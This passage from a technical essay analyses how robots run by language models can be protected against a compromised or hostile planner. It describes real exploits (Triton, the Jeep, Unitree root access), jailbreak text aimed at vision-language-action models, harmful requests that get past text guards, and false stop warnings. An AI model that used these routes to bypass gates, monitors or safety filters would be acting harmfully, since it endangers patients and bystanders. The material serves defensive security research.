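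Wilkinson and colleagues give three reasons why collisions remain despite the theorem's guarantee: the sensors never saw some obstacles, objects slipped in the gripper, and contact in the simulator sometimes disturbed the arm so that it no longer moved as commanded. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured the effect of perception error directly. When they placed the hazard estimate 50 millimeters from the true position, the filter lost 27 percent of its benefit. When the hazard itself moved 50 millimeters and the estimate stayed behind, the filter lost 72 percent. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), filters that learn what to avoid from images and a written instruction also reduced collisions without eliminating them, and the rates stayed high on some tasks.

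None of these tests used a hostile policy, and parts of the designs would need to change before facing one. An arm has to touch the object it is picking up, so every filter needs a way to exempt the target. Park and colleagues read the target from the model's attention, the internal weights that show which parts of the image it is using. This takes less than a millisecond and works well for an uncompromised model, but a model with a hidden trigger could presumably direct its attention to the object it was about to hit. Wilkinson and colleagues take the target from the task description, so whoever writes the task also decides what the arm may touch. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's system, a vision-language model names the hazard at the start. It misidentified the hazard in 6 of 624 episodes, and the filter then guarded the wrong object. An attacker might be able to cause the same mistake with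 a printed label.

The filters also respond differently when no acceptable command exists. Park and colleagues' filter stops the arm. The current version of Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter logs the model's original command and carries it out, which gives a hostile model full control in the situations it would try to create. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, the arm should stop or follow a prepared backup motion.

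### Safety-rated hardware and the rules for it

These filters run on ordinary computers and depend on neural networks to find objects. Industrial machines have long used much cruder devices whose failure behavior engineers can analyze. A safety laser scanner monitors a fixed zone around the machine and triggers a stop when anything enters it. Its duplicate internal channels check each other, so a fault in one also stops the machine. The scanner works independently of the planner, and its stop signal can go straight to a circuit in the motor drive that cuts the power that turns the wheels.

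On the hospital robot, the zone must reach at least 0.71 meters ahead at full speed, plus an allowance for measurement error. At 0.3 meters per second the robot needs only about 5 centimeters, so a smaller zone would let it approach the nurse. The scanner should select the zone based on the speed measured by safety-rated wheel sensors. If the planner made that choice, a hostile one would pick the small zone and drive fast.

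Standards rate such functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. That figure covers worn parts and random faults. It can't be used to estimate how often an attacker will succeed, because an attacker can cause the same failure every time.

Earlier editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, contained little about attackers. The 2025 edition makes the requirements for safety functions more explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements where an attack could affect safety. The standard covers industrial robots and the installations around them, so the hospital's delivery robot would normally come under other standards.

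The EU's Machinery Regulation is broader and is due to apply from January 20, 2027. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in that software, legitimate or not. Where the risk warrants it, control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks. A false notice in a corridor looks foreseeable by now, although it corrupts the planner's decisions without altering the software.

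The regulation also prohibits control systems with "self-evolving behaviour" from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. This comes close to requiring both an authorization gate and a physical limit. It's less clear whether the rule covers a language model whose weights stay fixed after installation.

### Triton and the safety layer's own boundary

Some industries have long required stricter separation. According to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Canadian nuclear regulation requires a power plant's safety systems to be completely separate from its control systems and as isolated as possible from each other. The main aim is to keep the safety systems simple. Separation also makes them harder to attack, although the Triton attack showed that it can fail.

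In 2017, attackers broke into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant had dedicated safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, that were meant to shut the process down if it became dangerous. The attackers reached the workstation that engineers used to program these controllers and installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' logic. Each controller had a physical key switch that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the switch in the position that allowed it.

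Some of the controllers then detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. The attackers probably hadn't intended the shutdown. If they had gained working control of the safety controllers, they could have disabled the shutdown function and then used the ordinary control system to make the process dangerous. In 2020 the US government sanctioned a Russian state research institute over the attack.

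The controllers' safety rating did not protect them, because the attackers used the same route as the plant's engineers. One of Sha's conditions for Simplex rules this out by requiring that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part or the software that connects the two. For a robot with a hostile planner, "faults" must include deliberate attempts to corrupt them.

On the hospital robot, the filter's settings need this protection as much as its code does. If someone changes the braking figure from 2 to 4 meters per second squared, the calculated stopping distance falls from 0.71 to 0.43 meters, and the robot will then hit a stationary person at about 1.06 meters per second while every check passes. The planner's computer should therefore be unable to write to the filter, and changing the filter should require someone to turn a key on the robot. The hospital also needs to check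 that the key is turned back afterward.

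## Isolation from compromised software (a helicopter, a car and Unitree robots)

Turning a key can stop an attacker from rewriting the filter, but not from bypassing it. All the gates described so far depend on commands reaching the motors only through them. On many robots, the planner, the gate and the motor driver run on one computer or share an unprotected network. An attacker who takes over any program there may be able to command the motors directly, switch off the gate or copy its signing keys, without getting a bad plan approved.

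Operating systems and separate processors are supposed to contain compromised software by isolating programs from each other. Researchers have tested this isolation on a military helicopter, a family car and several commercial robots. It worked on the helicopter, after engineers had rebuilt one of its computers, but failed on the car and the robots.

### A hostile camera on a helicopter

In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, broke into the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. They could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an account by researchers who then helped secure it. The break-in was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program.

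The program also used a quadcopter as a test vehicle. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) describes how the hackers, or red team, broke in through its Wi-Fi to the Linux system that ran its camera, and from there reached its encryption keys. They replaced the keys and took control from their own ground station.

Both aircraft had a flight computer, which controlled the motors, and a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The HACMS team rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, an operating system kernel that isolates programs from one another. The camera software still ran on Linux, but inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct access to the rest of the system. On the quadcopter, a separate component held the cryptographic keys, and only that component could pass messages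 toward the flight computer. It forwarded a command only after verifying that the command came from the ground station.

The red team then tried again, with advantages few real attackers have. It got all the code and documentation, access to all external communications, and root (full administrator rights) inside the camera's virtual machine. In February 2017, the helicopter flew a routine course in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. DARPA was confident enough to put two test pilots on board. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not disrupt the flight, and the safety pilot never touched the controls.

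From inside its partition, the red team could at worst send false data to the mission manager, which checked the data before using it. An attacker could still interrupt the quadcopter's camera, and the quadcopter's security goals did not cover radio jamming.

Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's developers, reports that DARPA invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and that they also failed. Neither failure proves the system secure, but the helicopter test is better evidence than most because the attackers started with full control of one side of the boundary.

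### How seL4 confines a program

On an ordinary Linux computer, a program with root can read another program's memory, stop it, or write to almost any device. Under seL4, a program can do only what its capabilities (in Hardy's sense) allow. The kernel stores them in a table, and the program can use them but can't forge new ones.

Suppose the hospital robot runs its planner, gate and motor driver as three components on seL4. The planner has a capability to send messages to the gate, and the gate has one to send messages to the driver. Only the driver has capabilities for the motor hardware. To send a message, a program names an entry in its own capability table. A hostile planner can name any entry, but none refers to the driver, so the kernel won't let it message the driver directly. The planner can't change the gate's memory either, because the kernel controls which memory each program can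 address.

The kernel is only about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers have proved the properties below mathematically and checked the proofs by computer, a stricter standard than the complete testing Anderson wanted.

| Property | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness | The C code behaves only in ways that the kernel's specification allows |
| Authority confinement | No component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it |
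| Integrity | No component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change |
| Confidentiality | No component can learn about another without permission, except through timing |
| Binary correctness | The compiled program also has these properties, on ARMv7 processors |

Because of the timing exception, one program might still infer what another is doing from how long operations take. The proofs also assume that the hardware works correctly. In 2018, the complete set of proofs applied only to the ARMv7 version of the kernel. The version with hardware support for virtual machines had only the proof of functional correctness, so the full set apparently didn't cover the camera partitions on the two aircraft.

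A correct kernel can still enforce the wrong policy. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one misplaced capability could give the planner a route to the motors. To avoid such mistakes, the HACMS team used a tool called CAmkES, which generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the configuration matches the description. In 2018, the proof for the program that sets up the capabilities at startup still applied only to a detailed model of the program, not to its code, and the proofs for the message-passing code covered only one kind of connection.

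The HACMS team wrote the mission software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out many memory errors and crashes but doesn't guarantee that a program does the right thing. Fisher says in *Formal Methods at Scale* that HACMS researchers also proved some properties of the whole system, including memory safety. But the argument from these proofs to the helicopter's security was still informal.

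### Moving a robot onto seL4

Boeing's engineers did most of the helicopter work themselves, in stages that a robot maker could follow. They first put the existing mission software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on the seL4 kernel. This added no security because all the software still shared that virtual machine. They then split it into several partitions connected by narrow channels and rewrote the critical parts to run directly on the kernel. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux. Smaller partitions give better isolation, but they slow communication and take more engineering work.

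ROS 2 normally runs on Linux, so a robot's planner and camera software could stay in a virtual machine while the gate and motor driver ran outside it. Collins Aerospace (2025) is already working on a similar system and reports an initial integration of seL4 with RapidEdge, its mission software for autonomous vehicles. RapidEdge handles the mission, autonomous behaviors and avoidance, and communicates over a network with a separate autopilot, a division much like the one between planner and controller. This is evidence that the software can run on seL4, but not that it can withstand an attacker.

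A robot's controller also needs processor time at regular intervals, or a walking robot may fall over. The proofs in the table guarantee limits on what a hostile program can read and change, but not that the controller runs on time.

### The chip between a Jeep's radio and its brakes

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) describes how Valasek and Miller took control of a 2014 Jeep Cherokee over the internet. According to Kaspersky's *Black Hat USA 2015* (2015), they first targeted the multimedia system and eventually reached it through its cellular connection.

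The multimedia processor couldn't send messages directly on the CAN bus, the internal network that links the engine, brakes and steering. A second chip sat between them, and its factory software could read messages on the bus but gave the multimedia processor no way to send driving commands. This looks like a good boundary because a small component on its own processor does one narrow job.

However, the multimedia processor could also install new software on the chip, and the chip didn't check who had written it. Valasek and Miller installed a version that passed their commands to the bus. The chip was therefore an effective boundary only while it ran its original software.

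Once Valasek and Miller could write to the Jeep's CAN bus, little could stop them, because any device on the bus can send messages to all the others and the messages carry no proof of who sent them. They could disable the transmission remotely, stop the engine and apply or disable the brakes at low speeds, and steer only when the Jeep was in reverse. CERT/CC, a center that coordinates warnings about software flaws, said an attacker could cause serious or fatal injury. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

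In 2016, the pair got past the limit on steering by sending false messages that overrode the correct ones, and made the Jeep turn sharply at speed (Fowler, 2016). This time they used a laptop plugged into the car, not a remote connection. But the attack showed that the car's limits on steering depended on messages that any device on the bus could forge.

### Unitree's robots in 2025

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range get root access to robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) and NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) both list the Go2 and B2 quadrupeds and the G1 and H1 humanoids as affected. All four models used the same built-in encryption keys, which Makris had published in July.

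The published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris said an attacker could also install hidden software that copied data and blocked new firmware, and that one infected robot could infect others nearby. Robey and colleagues had to jailbreak the Go2's language model to control the robot, but an attacker with root access can control it without the model.

The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On September 29, after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who worked on *SROS2*, advised owners to use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth, but said, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real."

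Makris had found an undocumented remote-access service in an earlier Unitree robot, the Go1. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reported that the researchers couldn't tell whether the company had put it there deliberately or through careless programming. Either way, someone could use the service to bypass any gate the owner had in place.

### From a chat service to the legs

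In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two separate ways to get root on the computer that controls the movement of the G1 EDU, another Unitree humanoid. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains that one went through the robot's AI chat service, which barely checked uploaded files. According to *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, an attacker on the same network didn't need to log in.

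Laflamme needed only an ordinary bug in the software around the language model and didn't have to trick the model itself. Provos and colleagues designed OpenSSH's split to contain this kind of failure. A chat service needs no authority over a robot's legs, but on this robot, anyone who broke into the chat service could control the legs. According to Laflamme, an attacker with root access could disable collision detection and other safety checks on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds.

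Laflamme's other attack worked over Bluetooth and relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any logged-in user the key to a G1 EDU without checking who owned the robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that Unitree added the check in July, which blocks the attack as Laflamme demonstrated it. Firmware released on September 1 reportedly blocks the rest, but Laflamme hasn't tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). One G1 could pass the attack to another, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

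Other makers' robots have had similar problems. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) describes a flaw in the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot that armed forces use. Anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it and operate its emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw let an attacker cut off the real operator. INCIBE's advisory listed no fix.

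These were all findings by researchers, not attacks by criminals. Researchers study Unitree's robots so often partly because they are cheap and easy to buy. A new public database includes 255 robot-specific flaws. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that an attacker could exploit 167 of them over a network with no login and no action by the user. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. The database contains only published flaws, so it can't show how many robots are vulnerable.

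### What has to surround the gate

The motor drives should accept commands only from the gate. On the hospital robot, the simplest way to ensure this is a dedicated cable from the gate's processor to the drives. If other devices share the cable, as they do on a CAN bus, each command needs a code that only the gate can produce. Remote-control apps, maintenance ports and the manufacturer's cloud service must also go through the gate, or the robot has the same problem as the Vision 60. A wired emergency stop can safely bypass the gate if it can only cut power to the motors.

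Nothing on the planner's side should be able to update the gate. The Jeep's multimedia processor could replace the software on the chip meant to restrict it, and in the Triton attack, the engineers' workstation could rewrite the safety controllers. Unitree's firmware updates had a related weakness. The company encrypted them, but an attacker could obtain the key and alter an update that the robot would accept, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). The flaw appeared to affect every Unitree model on sale in February 2026, although nobody had publicly documented how to insert an altered update into the normal update process.

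A digital signature would be better protection, provided the manufacturer keeps the private key off the robot. The planner's computer could then download the file but couldn't change it undetected. The gate should also reject older versions, because a genuine old update may contain a flaw that attackers have since learned to use.

Keys also need to be separated. On the original quadcopter, the red team could reach the keys through the camera software, and Unitree used the same keys across several models. Giving each robot its own key is not enough if that key also works on other robots. Each of Shark's robot vacuums had its own certificate for connecting to the company's cloud service, but a researcher found that one vacuum's certificate could be used to send commands to others in the same region. Shark fixed this in July 2026. On the hospital robot, the key that authorizes motor commands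 should stay inside the gate and work only on that robot.

An attacker who gets root on the planner's side must not be able to access the gate's memory. Otherwise, the attacker could read the SROS2 keys of every program on that computer and send validly signed messages as any of them. A kernel such as seL4 can provide this separation on one processor. But cameras and network cards can sometimes write to memory without going through the processor, so the designer also needs hardware that restricts those writes.

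A second processor gives the gate its own memory and computing time, so a planner that overloads its own computer can't delay a stop. It also reduces the risk from timing leaks and hardware flaws that the kernel's proofs don't cover. The Jeep example shows that a second processor helps only if the first can't reprogram it. A reasonable design for the hospital robot would put a microcontroller between the planner's computer and the motor drives, with a single data connection to the planner and a physical switch that blocks reprogramming.

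### What still gets through

None of these tests involved a language planner. The helicopter's camera didn't need to command the flight computer, so the HACMS team could block that route entirely, but a planner has to influence how the robot moves, so it needs some channel to the controller. On seL4, a planner that can send messages to the gate can put any request in them, and the kernel will deliver a request to drive to Station 103 as reliably as one for Station 101.

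The quadcopter's cryptographic component has the same limitation, because it checks that a command came from the ground station but not whether the command is sensible. If a language model at the ground station wrote the commands, a hostile command would still pass this check. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens both the HACMS approach and runtime monitoring on its own, which is a reason to use isolation and monitoring together.

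False data can also pass through a permitted channel. The helicopter's mission manager checked what the camera partition sent, but such checks can reject only data that looks wrong. If the hospital robot's location software runs in the same exposed partition as its camera, an attacker could falsify the position that AuthGuard-R's checks rely on. Moving the location software to the protected side would prevent this but add a large program to the trusted computing base.

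The HACMS team kept the channels between partitions as narrow as it could. If the planner sends the controller an English sentence instead of a station number, the channel is much wider, and seL4 cannot narrow it.

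## Controllers that take orders in plain language (Gemini Robotics)

A gate can block a trip to Station 103 because the planner has to submit the trip as a typed action, with the station number in its own field. Some newer robots have no such field because their controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes instructions in sentences. The planner can send any instruction it can put into words, and developers don't have to write a function for each task. But an authorization gate would have to predict what the robot will do in response to a sentence, and the VLA generates those actions only as the robot moves.

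Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics works this way, with a reasoning model as the planner and a VLA as the controller.

### What passes between the two models

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the current VLA on November 10. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, it can control any type of robot, from tabletop arms to full humanoids. The planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning), came out in July. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), specifies that it takes text, images, video and audio but produces only text. It has to call a tool to move anything. Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) explains that developers can declare a VLA as one of these tools and that the planner then delegates motor control to it. Google Search is another available tool, and it can bring strangers' text into the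 planner.

Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* uses laundry sorting to illustrate how the two models in version 1.5 interact. The reasoning model receives the request and pictures of the clothes, then writes the steps in plain language. The action model receives those steps and direct camera input, and does some reasoning of its own about how to carry out each step.

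The VLA processes its own view of the scene, so a hostile sign can reach it even if a filter has removed the sign's text from everything the planner reads. The VLA also does some of the planning. According to Google DeepMind (2025), version 1.5 could break a longer task into shorter segments on its own. A checker that examines only the planner's sentence therefore misses part of the plan, much as RoboGuard approved a trip to the laboratory without detecting that the route crossed a construction area.

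Developers can choose whether ER 2 sends orders as sentences, since it can also work through typed interfaces. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview* (2026) lists support for function calls and structured outputs. In one demonstration, ER 2 fetched a snack by calling the navigation and arm functions of Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot. A gate could check those calls like any others.

### Safety layers that depend on the planner

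Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, written for the 1.5 generation, sorts the safeguards into semantic, physical and operational layers. It compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. The semantic layer relies heavily on the models' own judgment. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) says that the system joining the two models includes explicit reasoning about safety violations.

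ER 2 extends this. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the planner can notice when someone comes too close and call a safety tool that stops the robot. Hansen and Xu found that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. Google DeepMind also released ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark that tests whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, recognizes impossible tasks and asks a person for help when unsure.

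All of this is useful when the planner has not been compromised, but an attacker who controls the planner can keep it from calling the safety tool. The Swiss cheese comparison works for accidents because the holes rarely line up by chance. A compromised planner removes every layer that consists of its own judgment, leaving only protections that work without it, such as a motion filter or a safety-rated scanner.

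Google DeepMind is fairly open about this limit. It says that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system", and in ER 2's model card it tells users not to rely on the models for safety-critical work, such as in healthcare and transportation. The hospital errand would probably violate those terms.

### When one network does both jobs

Other robots have no separate planner. A person gives the VLA an instruction directly, or a general-purpose language model controls the arm. Liu and colleagues point out that an end-to-end VLA may never expose a plan. The designer can then check only the instruction and the resulting motion, and has no point between them at which to withhold authority. Some models write out their reasoning, which may help a monitor, but the movements don't have to match it.

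The model's willingness to refuse then matters much more, and recent tests give little reason to rely on it. Popular AI (2026), in *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison*, reports on RoboHarm, a test published by the group Robocurve. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, each controlled a pair of real arms and received orders for five hazardous tasks. In 300 trials there were 22 explicit refusals, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. (A trial without a refusal didn't necessarily end in harm, because an arm can also fail at the task.)

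*Inspect Robots* (2026) gave six language models four of the RoboHarm instructions. Four of the six refused in most trials to mutilate a human-shaped object. So current models sometimes refuse instructions when controlling robots, but whether they refuse depends heavily on the task.

### "Put the cup down"

Suppose the hospital robot has an arm and is holding a cup of hot tea. The planner sends the VLA the sentence "Put the cup down." The arm could lower the cup gently or drop it, and the cup could end up on the bedside table, halfway over the table's edge, on the patient's blanket or on a medical device. All of these outcomes fit the sentence, and the VLA selects one based on its camera images and the patterns it learned in training.

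A hostile planner can also choose when to send the sentence. The same ordinary order becomes dangerous if it arrives while the arm is above the patient.

A designer could check the order at three places:

| Check on | What the check can know | What it could stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence | The wording, and any context that comes with it | "Pour the tea on the patient" | Where the cup will end up |
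| A fixed menu of skills | The skill, the object and the destination | Placing the cup anywhere but the approved table | A wrong position estimate, or a clumsy placement |
| The motion | Positions, speeds and tracked obstacles | An arm moving too fast near someone's face | Whose tea it is, and whether anyone asked for it |

The checks on the sentence and the menu can finish before the arm moves. A motion check on a VLA usually can't, because the model generates its movements in short segments. Early in the movement, no part of the system, including the filter, has the full path to the table. The excavator's gateway could approve a complete motion in advance because trusted software had generated all of it.

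Some designs avoid this by fixing the shape of the movement. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) includes a pouring system that first validates the values in the planner's call, then checks whether a prepared motion template is feasible with them. The checker can examine the whole movement, but the robot can only pour in ways that somebody has prepared.

### Harmful reasons behind ordinary orders

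Checking the sentence is the easiest option to add to an existing VLA because it requires no change to the robot. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested how well this works when the order is ordinary and only the reason for it is harmful.

The researchers used five simulated kitchen tasks, such as turning on a stove or putting cream cheese in a bowl. A language model wrote harmful reasons for each task, such as that the cream cheese would make a dog sick. Each reason had three versions, which implied the harm, stated it as a fact or announced it outright, and there was also a harmless version of similar length. The task, objects and scene stayed the same. Of 75 reasons, 51 passed checks on their content, and the researchers ran seven per task on the robot from five starting layouts.

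One of the two VLAs, π0.5, did the task almost every time, whatever the reason for it. Three widely used text guards, models trained to flag harmful requests, mostly did so only when the harm was stated bluntly.

| Reason given | π0.5 completed the task | Llama Guard 3 flagged | WildGuard flagged | Qwen3Guard flagged | Human annotators called it harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 97.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
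| Harm implied | 95.4% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| Harm stated as fact | 96.6% | 33% | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Harm announced outright | 95.4% | 92% | 98% | 94% | 100% |

When the harm was implied, 87 to 95 percent of runs ended with the task done and no flag raised, depending on the guard. Given the human figures, it is hard to argue that the requests were merely ambiguous.

These guards' default thresholds were suited to chat, so Karne and Balaji also recalibrated them on harmless robot instructions. When the guards wrongly flagged 1 to 3 percent of harmless orders, they still let through half to nine tenths of the implied-harm runs. To let through less than half, most guards had to flag about 10 percent of harmless orders. At that rate, a hospital robot that handles a hundred harmless orders a day would raise about ten false alarms daily.

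The other VLA, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the bare task in 19 of 20 runs but completed none of the 560 runs that included a reason, even when the reason was harmless. Karne and Balaji attribute these failures to the extra words, because the model's training had paired each task with a single fixed sentence. A test that counted only harmful requests would have given this model a perfect safety score.

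They also tested probes, simple classifiers trained to separate harmful from harmless instructions using a VLA's internal activity. The probes were almost perfect on the language and vision-language models that the two VLAs were built from, but did worse after robot training, especially when the harm was implied. Used as a monitor on π0.5, the probe flagged only 12 to 16 percent of harmful instructions. A classifier that only counted words did almost as well as the near-perfect probes, so those probes may have been detecting vocabulary more than intent.

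The study covers one simulated kitchen and two VLAs trained for it, so the exact rates may not carry over to other robots. The test also overstates how well the guards would work against a hostile planner. In these experiments the harmful reason was always somewhere in the text, but a planner that writes the VLA's instructions can leave it out and send only "turn on the stove". None of the guards flagged any of the bare instructions, because nothing in them indicated harm. Karne and Balaji suggest that guards should reason about what an act will do in its context. That would help when someone's hand is on the stove, but less when the person at risk is not in view.

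### Hostile text aimed at the VLA

An attacker may also want the robot to abandon its task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) adapted automated methods for jailbreaking chatbots to VLAs. Hostile text supplied once, at the start of a task, could make commonly used VLAs produce any action the attacker chose, and the effect often lasted well into the task. The text didn't have to mention anything harmful, so a guard that looks for harmful requests could miss it.

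Their search used the model's weights, which anyone can download for an open model. Google DeepMind offers its VLAs only to early-access partners, so the same search would be much harder for an outsider. But a hostile planner can already deliver such text, because its output is the VLA's input. Unless something rejects them, strings that no person would write will reach the VLA along with ordinary sentences.

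Google DeepMind's own jailbreak results mostly concern the planner side of the boundary. On the day it released the new VLA, it also released a benchmark called ASIMOV-Jailbreak and reported 99.5 percent jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). Argon is a general-purpose model, so the figure suggests that a planner built on it would be hard to jailbreak, but it doesn't show what the VLA would do if hostile text reached it.

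OpenVLA-OFT's failures suggest a cruder attack. If one harmless extra sentence can make a model fail, anyone who can add a sentence to its instructions can stop the robot from working.

### Tool contracts above the VLA (ETA)

Chen, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *ETA*, go back to a fixed menu while still allowing a VLA as one of the items on it. ETA stands for Embodied Task Agent, and its open-source version is called OpenETA. The planner proposes a structured command cₜ from the goal, the latest observation and its working memory. A program called the Interface then decides what happens:

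aₜ = dispatch(cₜ) if the gate passes, and otherwise nothing.

The gate checks the command's structure, the source of its information, the planner's authority and whether required evidence is present. For example, it blocks a movement if nobody has confirmed which object is the target.

Each tool has a contract that specifies its name, its parameters, the code that runs when the planner calls it, and whether the tool can change the physical world. The planner cannot call an unregistered controller, send its own joint commands, or rewrite contracts while the robot is running. It may write "skills", but these are only text advice, and every physical step they recommend must still go through a tool.

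After each action that changes the world, the planner must get a new observation before it takes the next step that depends on the scene. If observations keep failing, the robot stops. This prevents a planner from submitting ten moves based on one old picture, but it requires more calls to a slow model.

The default registry has 44 tools, including ones that search the web and run limited code, and a designer would have to examine each as a possible way around the gate. The smallest version of OpenETA has three tools, for observing, marking a point and moving to a position. These are easy to review, but the contract is still only as narrow as the parameters it accepts, and the positions allowed can include dangerous movements when the gripper is holding a knife.

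The VLA is the hardest tool to check. If its contract has one parameter, a free-form instruction, the gate can confirm only that the planner supplied text, so the problem with the cup recurs. One call may also start many seconds of movement, so a rule of one action at a time gives the planner's checker few chances to intervene. Chen and colleagues say that the Interface still checks a VLA's action and verifies the result, but checking the result can detect spilled tea only after the spill.

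Even a gate that checks individual actions can let unsafe ones through when the planner misbehaves. *LEASH* (2026) tested such a gate with several planners. The gate passed 25 to 33 unsafe actions from GPT-6 Luna, depending on the setup, and 13 from Gemini 4 Argon. Neither model was under an attacker's control.

### How much a robot needs free-form orders

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and no VLA or other model trained for the tasks, OpenETA solved 92 of 130 simulated manipulation tasks on the first attempt and 117 in at least one of five attempts. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker planner, it solved 62 in at least one of five. These scores suggest that a capable planner can do a lot of tabletop work through a small, checkable interface, but they do not measure resistance to attack.

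The case for free-form control is strongest for movements that are hard to describe with coordinates, such as tying knots and sealing a ziplock bag with a five-fingered hand. Parada reports that the July version could do both. Free-form orders also let users ask for things the designers never thought of, which is a large part of why people want such robots.

A robot can use a dexterous VLA without letting the planner give it open-ended orders. The planner could choose "seal bag" or "place cup" from a menu, with the object and destination in typed fields, and trusted software could write the sentence that the VLA receives. A gate could then compare the fields with a signed mission, and a hostile planner couldn't send the VLA its own text. The VLA would still take input from its surroundings and might put the cup in the wrong place, so the robot would also need a motion filter and a check of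 the table afterward.

This is a minor limitation in work with a known set of jobs. EconoTimes reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5 reached a 96 percent success rate in a pick-and-pack pilot at Mercedes-Benz, where the parts and bins could presumably be listed. It is a much greater limitation in a private home. In the hospital, a nurse who asks for a task that isn't on the menu would have to wait for a person to approve it or do the task without the robot.

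## Attacks within the permissions (false safety alarms)

A robot's permitted commands must include "stop", however few there are. Designers usually let almost anything stop a robot because they presume a stationary robot is harmless. An attacker who only wants to keep the robot from working can therefore succeed without getting a forbidden action past a gate.

The formal definition of mission hijacking doesn't cover false safety alarms, because stopping is an authorized action. Chepuri and Srivastava's list of attacks includes false warnings that keep a robot stopped, but none of their 240 trials included one, and their proofs don't cover availability.

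### Warnings the planner can't check

Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, tested such warnings on a simulated household robot at the University of Haifa. The robot's planner receives a picture of the room, a transcript of nearby speech and the current task, then replies with one of 25 actions, including stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attacker can add only a few words to the transcript. Unlike the speech in RIPA, which redirected a robot, these words are ordinary orders to stop or reports of a hazard, so a filter has no malicious wording to find.

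An attacker could play the words through a cheap speaker hidden near the robot. Steinberg and Gal concede that anyone close enough to hide a speaker could also unplug the robot or block its path. The attack is more serious if someone breaks into a cloud speech-recognition service, because they could then stop a whole fleet at once.

When the prompt presented speech as trustworthy, one of the five most effective phrases stopped Qwen3-VL-32B in 84 percent of trials, Gemini-3-Flash in 71 percent, GPT-5-Nano in 70 percent and InternVL3.5-38B in 45 percent. All four models are much less capable than today's best, and the team inserted the words as text instead of playing them to a physical robot.

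Direct orders to stop generally worked better than hazard reports. Across all conditions, reports of a spill on the floor stopped the robot 2.4 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for reports of a fault inside the motor. The planner could look at the floor but had no reading of the motor's temperature.

Qwen apparently stops because it follows instructions in general, not because of its safety training. A version with that training largely removed stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 13.8 percent for the ordinary version.

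### Why two different warnings worked better than one repeated

The team also gave each model two or three warnings at once, either the same one repeated or different ones. The table shows how often the robot stopped.

| Warnings | Gemini | GPT-5-Nano | InternVL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74.2% | 64.6% | 38.3% | 70.0% |
| Same one twice | 75.0% | 69.4% | 35.8% | 45.8% |
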